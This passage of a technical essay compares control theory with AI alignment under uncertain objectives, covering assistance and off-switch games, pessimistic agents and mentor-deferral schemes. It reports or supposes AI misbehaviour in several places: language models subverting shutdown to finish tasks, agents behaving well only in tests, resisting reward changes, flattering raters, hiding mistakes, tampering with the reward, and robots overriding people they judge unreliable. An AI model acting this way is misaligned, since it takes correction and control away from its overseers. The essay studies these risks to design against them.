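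Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games that is easy to solve. They begin with a robot that treats the person as a demonstrator who ignores it, which is the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the two are building one of two shapes from blocks. The square shape needs a block at the side next, while the tall one can take a block at the side or on top. The person wants the square and puts a block at the side. The robot reasons that somebody building the tall shape would have done the same half the time. If its belief in the square was $b$, it rises to only

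$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

A belief of 0.3 rises to 0.46, so the robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape and completes it. If $b$ starts below one third, the robot completes the tall shape whatever the person does.

The robot can fix this by assuming that the person is trying to inform it. Someone who wants the tall shape has a slight reason not to put a block on the side, because the robot would take it as evidence for the square. A robot that accounts for this interprets a side block as a request for the square, and both goals become achievable whatever the robot believed at first.

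This interpretation can also be wrong. Suppose a person wants the tall shape and has two equally good moves. If they choose without thinking about the robot, they will put the block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the square. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a more extreme case, in which strategies that use actions purely as signals can teach the robot as fast as possible but perform arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals wrongly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that responsiveness is valuable even when the model of the person is inaccurate, because it gives the person more control over the outcome. That seems right if the person can see the mistake and correct it before the last block is in place.

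Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved guarantees for a repeated game. In each of $T$ rounds, the person has a possibly different preference and takes an action that the assistant can see. The assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Their algorithms earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of that benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt T$. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

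These are the strongest guarantees so far for learning in assistance games, but they assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round. A robot that is uncertain of its objective often sees only a proxy for the reward, or nothing at all. The guarantees also apply to totals over many rounds with bounded rewards, so they offer little protection against a single early, irreversible mistake.

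The guarantees also require that the preferences do not depend on what the players do. Suppose that there are $N$ possible preferences, that the person has only $N-1$ signals, and that the assistant earns 1 for guessing the preference and 0 otherwise. An opponent who chooses each preference after studying the earlier rounds can hold the players to a success rate of one half, while some fixed code would have succeeded at least $(N-1)/N$ of the time. With ten preferences, that is 90%. The weaker guarantee, 63% of that, would be 57%, so it fails too, though it could still hold with three preferences. Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat the assistant, but a system that recommends news or music does change what its users want, and the proofs don't cover it.

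### Choices without a right answer

People sometimes can't rank two options at all. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers usually collect preference data by making people pick one of two answers, even when neither seems better. A person who has to choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time, and a robot that assumes every question has a right answer will conclude that the person is unreliable.

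In the off-switch game, a robot defers less if it mistakes choices between incomparable options for errors. Suppose half of the recorded choices were of this kind and the person in effect tossed a coin. The robot counts half of these as mistakes and estimates an error rate of 25%, even if the person never errs when there is a right answer. If the robot is 80% sure that its action is good, it will override anyone it believes errs more than 20% of the time, so it acts without asking. Letting people answer "I can't say" would remove the false evidence.

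Benavoli and colleagues also propose a basis for obeying a shutdown command that does not depend on the robot being uncertain. The robot ranks outcomes first by whether it obeyed and considers the task only to break ties, so no gain on the task can justify disobedience. But even a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of disobeying then outweighs the whole task, so a useful robot would need a threshold below which it ignores such chances.

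Getting a trained system to adopt the ranking is a further problem. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Developers intend system prompt instructions to take precedence over others, but most of the models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt.

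### Caution without expecting an answer

A robot that defers to get information stops deferring once it no longer needs it. The pessimistic agents in earlier sections are cautious because a bad outcome remains possible, whether or not they expect to learn anything. In inverse reward design, for example, the robot goes around the lava even though it has no one to ask.

The table compares the averaging robot and the pessimistic robot in the off-switch game, for a person who errs 5% of the time. The averaging robot uses expected values. The pessimistic robot uses the formula for an adversary that is penalized for its changes, with a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 2$. Switching off scores 0 for both robots.

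| Probability that the action is good | Averaging robot: act | Averaging robot: defer | Pessimistic robot: act | Pessimistic robot: defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | **5.5** | −8.2 | −2.4 |
| 90% | 8.0 | **8.5** | −5.4 | **0.2** |
| 99% | **9.8** | 9.4 | −0.8 | **3.9** |
| 99.9% | **9.98** | 9.49 | 3.7 | **5.5** |
| 99.99% | **9.998** | 9.499 | **7.7** | 5.7 |

The averaging robot stops deferring when it is 95% sure, while the pessimistic robot still defers at 99.9%. The pessimistic robot also acts alone eventually, but at 60% it switches itself off because the person might miss a mistake. Only a strict maximin robot never acts alone, as long as −10 remains in its set. It never defers either, because deferring to a fallible person has a worst case of −0.5, so it always switches itself off.

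Pessimism therefore makes caution last longer but makes the robot less useful. It does not require an available, well-informed person, but it works only if the bad outcome is among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey's faulty robot believed that the risky path was worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe path's 1, so a maximin rule would also have chosen the risky path.

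## Whether error in an objective can be measured

Pessimism could not help Carey's faulty robot because the bad case was not in its set of objectives. Every guarantee for a set of objectives depends on where the set came from. Control engineers base their sets largely on measurements, and their feedback loops also need a sensor to measure the error they correct. It is much less clear what could provide the basis for a set of objectives or measure the error in an objective.

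### Where engineers get their sets

Equipment manufacturers supply some of the bounds. If a manufacturer guarantees an actuator's gain to within 5%, the engineer designs for every gain between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. For other quantities, engineers run identification experiments, in which they send the plant a known input, record the output and fit a model. The residual is the difference between the model's output and the recorded output.

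Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, pointed out that an engineer can attribute a residual entirely to noise or entirely to model error. They wrote that no theory existed for systematically choosing the bounds on noise and model error, and that engineers run many experiments to try to separate the two.

Smith and Doyle's method tests bounds that somebody has already proposed. The engineer looks for a combination of noise and model error, both within their bounds, that reproduces the recorded data exactly. Suppose the proposed bounds are a gain between 0.9 and 1.1 and sensor noise of at most 0.2. An input of 1 produces a reading of 1.25. A gain of 1.1 with noise of 0.15 explains this, so the model passes. An input of 10 then produces a reading of 12.5, but the bounds allow at most 11.2, so the model fails.

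The engineer can repair the model by raising the upper limit on the gain to 1.23 or by raising the limit on the noise to 1.5. Either change explains both readings. An input of 100 would help show which limit was wrong, because a reading near 125 would suggest it was the gain limit and a reading below 111.5 would suggest it was the noise limit.

Smith and Doyle call "model validation" a misleading term because an experiment can only invalidate a model. A model that has passed every test may still fail the next one. Their test uses data sorted by frequency, while *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) works directly with signals recorded over time.

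Newer methods construct the set from the data, but they have the same limitation. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) computes both the smallest uncertainty that could explain the data and the largest that the data allow. Suppose a thermometer accurate to half a degree shows that a draft has cooled a room by 2 degrees. The smallest draft that explains this reading cools the room by 1.5 degrees, and the largest by 2.5. If a later reading shows 4 degrees of cooling, the smaller bound rises to 3.5. More data can raise that bound but never lower it, so a designer who relies on it will underestimate the worst draft until one close to it has happened. The larger bound exists only if the data and the model together limit every possible disturbance.

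*Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when the data do not vary enough to set every bound, assumptions about the model's structure can supply the rest. But if the assumed structure is wrong, the calculated bounds are too narrow. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) therefore advises engineers to refit the model to data from several different inputs and compare the actual spread of the results with the theoretical spread. It describes validation as rather subjective and pragmatic.

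Engineers also lack certified uncertainty sets, but they can check a sensor, vary an input, and run tests that the plant will fail if the bounds are wrong enough.

### People's choices as measurements

Preferences have no manufacturer's tolerance, so the evidence has to come from what people choose, say and do. A common model of choice says that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability

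$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,d}}$$

where $d$ is how much better A really is for the person and $k$ is how reliably the person picks the better answer. If people pick A 70% of the time, then $kd$ is 0.85. This fits a difference of 0.85 with a reliability of 1, or a difference of 0.085 with a reliability of 10. It also fits a difference of −0.85 with a reliability of −1, which describes people who prefer B but tend to pick the worse answer.

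More comparisons of the same kind make the figure of 0.85 more precise but don't separate its two factors. Smith and Doyle's problem with residuals arises here too, because the same record fits one set of preferences with few mistakes and another with many. If the designer assumes nothing about $k$, the negative of every reward that fits the data also fits, so the set of fitting rewards is no use as a guide.

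Raters may pick the worse answer on particular kinds of question, even if they usually pick the better one. For example, they may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds more confident. Developers can measure this where they know the right answer, by giving raters solved math problems and counting their errors. The check is of limited use for questions that nobody can answer independently, which are often the ones where a capable agent would be most useful.

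Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the ambiguity is more fundamental. A person who picks A may be expressing an ethical commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system's future answers, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of behavioral data can settle what people ought to choose. This is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result, and it understates what data can reveal in some of these cases. If people change their answer once somebody explains the options, the first answer was probably a misunderstanding. Asking again a month later exposes many whims. But someone still has to decide which answer counts, because the data don't determine that.

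This difficulty affects Liu and colleagues' maximin method, whose guarantee requires the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward. They say that no principled method exists for choosing $r$, and they picked it by worst-case score, which gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A good score is not evidence that the value is correct, because for any fixed policy that raises the proxy reward, assuming a higher correlation improves the guarantee whether or not the assumption is true.

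A designer could try to estimate the correlation between the proxy and the true reward by having people rate a sample of situations. If the correlation between the proxy and the ratings is 0.4 in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. With 10,000 ratings it narrows to between 0.38 and 0.42. However, these intervals are for the correlation with the ratings, not with the true reward. Suppose the ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. Correlations behave like the cosines of angles, so the proxy is 66° from the ratings, and the ratings are 37° from the true reward. The proxy could then be anywhere from 29° to 103° from the true reward, a correlation between 0.87 and −0.23. The designer can be sure that this correlation is positive only if the ratings correlate with the true reward at more than 0.92, which nobody can measure without access to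 the true reward.

The agent may also change the measurement. A room doesn't alter the thermometer that measures it, but an agent that earns reward from ratings may flatter the raters or hide its mistakes. The error in the ratings then depends on the agent's policy, and optimization tends to increase that error.

### Changing the objective after seeing the result

Control engineers can often manage without measuring an error in the objective, because they adjust its weights after seeing a simulation. They only need to recognize a bad result, even if they can't write down what they want. AI developers can do the same by revising a reward and retraining.

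Tuning the weights by repeated testing works well in LQR partly because the gain changes smoothly with the weights, so an engineer can approach a good setting in small steps. Where the optimal policy jumps from one corner of the feasible set to another, a revision to the weights may change nothing or may replace the whole policy. If it replaces the policy, earlier tests reveal little about the new one.

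Testing each new policy thoroughly takes a lot of work. If a policy does something harmful in one situation out of 10,000, developers need about 30,000 random test situations for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. They also have to recognize the harm when they see it. Anyone can see that a simulated aircraft is oscillating, but an expert may need weeks to find a flaw in a long piece of software or a financial plan.

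Tuning by inspection also requires trials that do no lasting damage and an agent that accepts revision. A simulated LQR controller cannot influence the engineer who changes its weights. But an agent that plans to maximize its current reward has a reason to avoid a change, and one that can tell tests from real use has a reason to behave well only in tests. The method is therefore reasonable for agents whose behavior people can check and undo, but it becomes less reliable as agents grow more capable.

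### Costs revealed after the action

One branch of control theory allows the objective to change at every step. In online nonstochastic control, an imaginary adversary picks both the disturbances and the cost functions. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, study a linear plant

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

with known matrices $A$ and $B$. The adversary can choose any disturbance $w_t$ up to a fixed size and any convex cost function $c_t$ that doesn't change too steeply.

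The controller starts with a gain $K$ that keeps the plant stable, and adds a correction based on the last $H$ disturbances:

$$u_t = -Kx_t + \sum_{i=1}^{H} M_i\,w_{t-i}$$

After each action, it does three things:

1. It works out the disturbance from the new state, as $w_t = x_{t+1} - Ax_t - Bu_t$.
2. It uses the revealed cost function to calculate approximately what the step would have cost if it had used other values of the matrices $M_i$ all along.
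3. It moves the $M_i$ a small step in the direction that would have lowered that cost.

Agarwal and colleagues base the correction on past disturbances because this makes the state linear in the $M_i$. The cost is then convex in the $M_i$, so gradient descent doesn't get stuck in a poor local minimum. They prove that over $T$ steps the total cost exceeds that of the best fixed linear controller, chosen in hindsight, by at most an amount that grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. The designer has to assume the general conditions on the costs but doesn't need to specify a set of candidate objectives.

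The result depends on the second step, because the controller learns the cost function after it acts. Suppose a household wants 22 °C every day, the thermostat starts at 20 °C, and each day's cost is the squared error. If the household reveals its cost function after the first day, the thermostat can switch to 22 °C, and the total cost over 100 days is 4. If the household never reveals it, the thermostat stays at 20 °C and the total is 400. If a faulty display reports a preference for 19 °C, the thermostat moves to 19 °C and the total is 895, although its regret measured with the reported costs is small.

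Later work relaxes many of the other conditions. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) covers plants whose matrices the controller does not know. *Online Nonstochastic Control with Adversarial and Static Constraints* (2023) adds changing constraints, which the controller also learns after it acts. In *Bandit Linear Control* (2020), the controller sees only the cost of the action it took, not what other actions would have cost. It still has to observe that cost correctly.

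Low regret also means little if the benchmark is weak. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) gives the example of a plant with no disturbances and costs that are always lowest at the same nonzero state. A controller of the form $u=-Kx$ that stabilizes the plant drives the state to zero instead, so matching the best such controller does not show good performance. In *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (2026), Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues prove a $\sqrt T$ regret bound against a stronger benchmark, the best steady state that a controller with an added constant input can hold.

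An AI agent sometimes gets feedback that helps measure the error in its objective. For example, a program passes or fails its tests, and a customer keeps or returns a product. But for many objectives, the harm from an error appears years later or is never quantified.

### Steering by feedback

Researchers disagree about how much feedback can do without an accurate measure of the objective. Perrier argues that control theory offers a more rigorous way to specify objectives, including uncertain cost functions, and illustrates the approach with a small model. In the model, each training update changes a neural network's weights, with some random noise. A safety score, such as a measure of toxicity, is a known linear function of the weights plus more noise, and an LQR controller chooses the updates. The model shows how to handle noise in training, but Perrier takes the target and the formula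 for the score as given, so the model does not address a score that measures the wrong thing.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, also want AI safety to draw on control theory. They warn that control methods are hard to transfer directly because these methods rely on explicit equations, and a neural network represents its behavior only implicitly.

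A more ambitious proposal is to apply feedback control to an AI system's values while the system learns or helps to build its successors. Supporters compare this to flying to Mars, where a rocket has to correct its course along the way because nobody could aim it precisely enough at launch. Developers would start with a reasonably well-behaved system, test it often, and retrain it whenever it drifted. They could pause the system between rounds so that corrections never came too late.

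Critics reply that a rocket's crew knows where Mars is and how far off course they are, while developers can measure neither the values they are aiming for nor how far a system is from them. If developers could measure both, the critics say, they could train the system directly towards the target and would hardly need control theory. This last claim goes too far, because retraining that corrects one behavior can disturb others, and control theory deals with side effects of this kind. The point about measurement is stronger. When a controller regulates a room's temperature, stronger feedback reduces the effect of disturbances but makes the room follow a faulty thermometer more closely. Suppose the controller multiplies the measured temperature error by 10. A draft that would cool the room by 3 degrees then cools it by only 0.27, but a thermometer that reads 3 degrees too high makes the room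 2.7 degrees too cold. With a multiplier of 100, the draft cools the room by only 0.03 degrees, but the faulty thermometer makes it 2.97 degrees too cold.

Detecting a change in a system is easier than measuring its distance from a target. Smith and Doyle suggest using their validation test to monitor a plant in operation. Slow wear gradually increases the model error needed to explain the data, and a sudden fault makes it jump. Developers can similarly run the same tests on each new version of a system and compare the results with the last version's. This could keep the system close to a version that people trust, but the comparison can't show whether the trusted version had the right values or whether a given change is an improvement.

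Others rely less on control theory's methods and more on continuing human feedback. They think new technology will create situations that nobody considered when the system was trained, so any plausible approach needs a way to learn what people want in those situations. They acknowledge that this differs from steering a car in an important way, because a driver knows the destination while people are often still working out what they want, and an agent that helps them do so can influence the answer.

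### Doubts that a true objective exists

The guarantees for uncertain rewards in the earlier sections all compare a policy with a true reward function. Spizzirri denies that a single function could represent human values, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, but if Berlin is right, some pairs have no correct ranking. For example, the designer of a content moderation system has to balance free expression against user safety, and Spizzirri holds that there are no correct weights to discover.

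If this is right, no uncertainty set of utility functions can contain the truth, but such a set can still be useful. Suppose one moderation policy scores 5 for expression and 5 for safety, and a second scores 7 and 6. The second is better whatever positive weights the two values receive, so a designer can recommend it without believing that any particular weights are correct. A third policy that scores 9 and 3 beats the second only if expression gets more than 60% of the weight. Spizzirri is right that choosing between the second and third means weighing the values, choosing arbitrarily or asking people to decide. Recommending the second policy over the first also assumes that the two scores cover everything that matters.

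A further objection is that the meaning of a value can change after the designer writes it down. Spizzirri's example is a system trained to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. If the system becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match its reasoning, the original definition no longer distinguishes honest explanations from false ones. Spizzirri objects only to fixed specifications, and considers even those often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. This position is compatible with continuing feedback, but it leaves open how to tell a good revision from a bad one.

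### An agent that asks when the worst case looks bad

Instead of measuring the error in an objective, a designer can have the agent avoid anything unprecedented unless a trusted person does it first. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that works this way. It considers a very large collection of world-models, each of which predicts its observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

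1. It collects the most probable models until together they account for more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, such as 99%. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the price of an adversary's changes.)
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward over those models.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
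4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The safety result concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. For the true world, imagine a twin that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the twin's probability relative to the true world's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, with probability at least

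$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true world and $c_E$ is the twin's probability relative to it. If $w$ is 0.5 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.999995.

The proof never uses the fact that $E$ is bad, so the designer doesn't have to describe the disaster or include it in the reward. The agent is therefore as reluctant to cause unprecedented good events as bad ones. Even so, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. In one example, where heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a coin, the agent outperforms the mentor by learning to choose heads more than half the time.

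The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's models, and the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor.
- The agent observes a reward at every step, and the reward never falls below some positive minimum.
- Recognizing $E$ takes no more computation than the agent's models can perform.
- The mentor does not cause the disaster. Once $E$ has happened, the theorem no longer covers it.

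Cohen and Hutter make the first assumption plausible by including an enormous range of models, but this makes the agent impossible to run in practice. The performance results also hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that may be.

The agent might also avoid tampering with its reward, though Cohen and Hutter argue this only informally. Suppose an operator types in the reward, and the agent considers two explanations: the reward is whatever somebody types, or it is the operator's satisfaction. Taking over the keyboard is worth 1 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.7 under both. An agent that averages over the explanations and gives the first a probability of 80% expects 0.82 from taking over, so it tampers. The pessimistic agent values tampering at its worst case, 0.1, and keeps working, provided that the second explanation is still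 in the set it considers.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses neither world-models nor observed rewards. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. When it asks its mentor for help, it learns only what the mentor would do. The goal is to keep the product of these probabilities close to what the mentor would achieve. This is demanding because an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

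There is a proof that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent can then act alone in situations close to ones it has asked about and otherwise ask for help, a rule that *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also uses. Over time, both the total added risk and the rate of asking approach zero.

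Both the negative result and the exception assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Since the agent's rule never uses the payoffs, the guarantee holds for every payoff function with this property. Those functions form an uncertainty set for objectives that can be defined without measuring the objective. The designer instead has to trust the mentor and describe situations so that similar descriptions call for similar actions. For example, two commands to delete files can differ by one character but have very different consequences. If they are described as nearly identical, the agent may delete the wrong files without asking.
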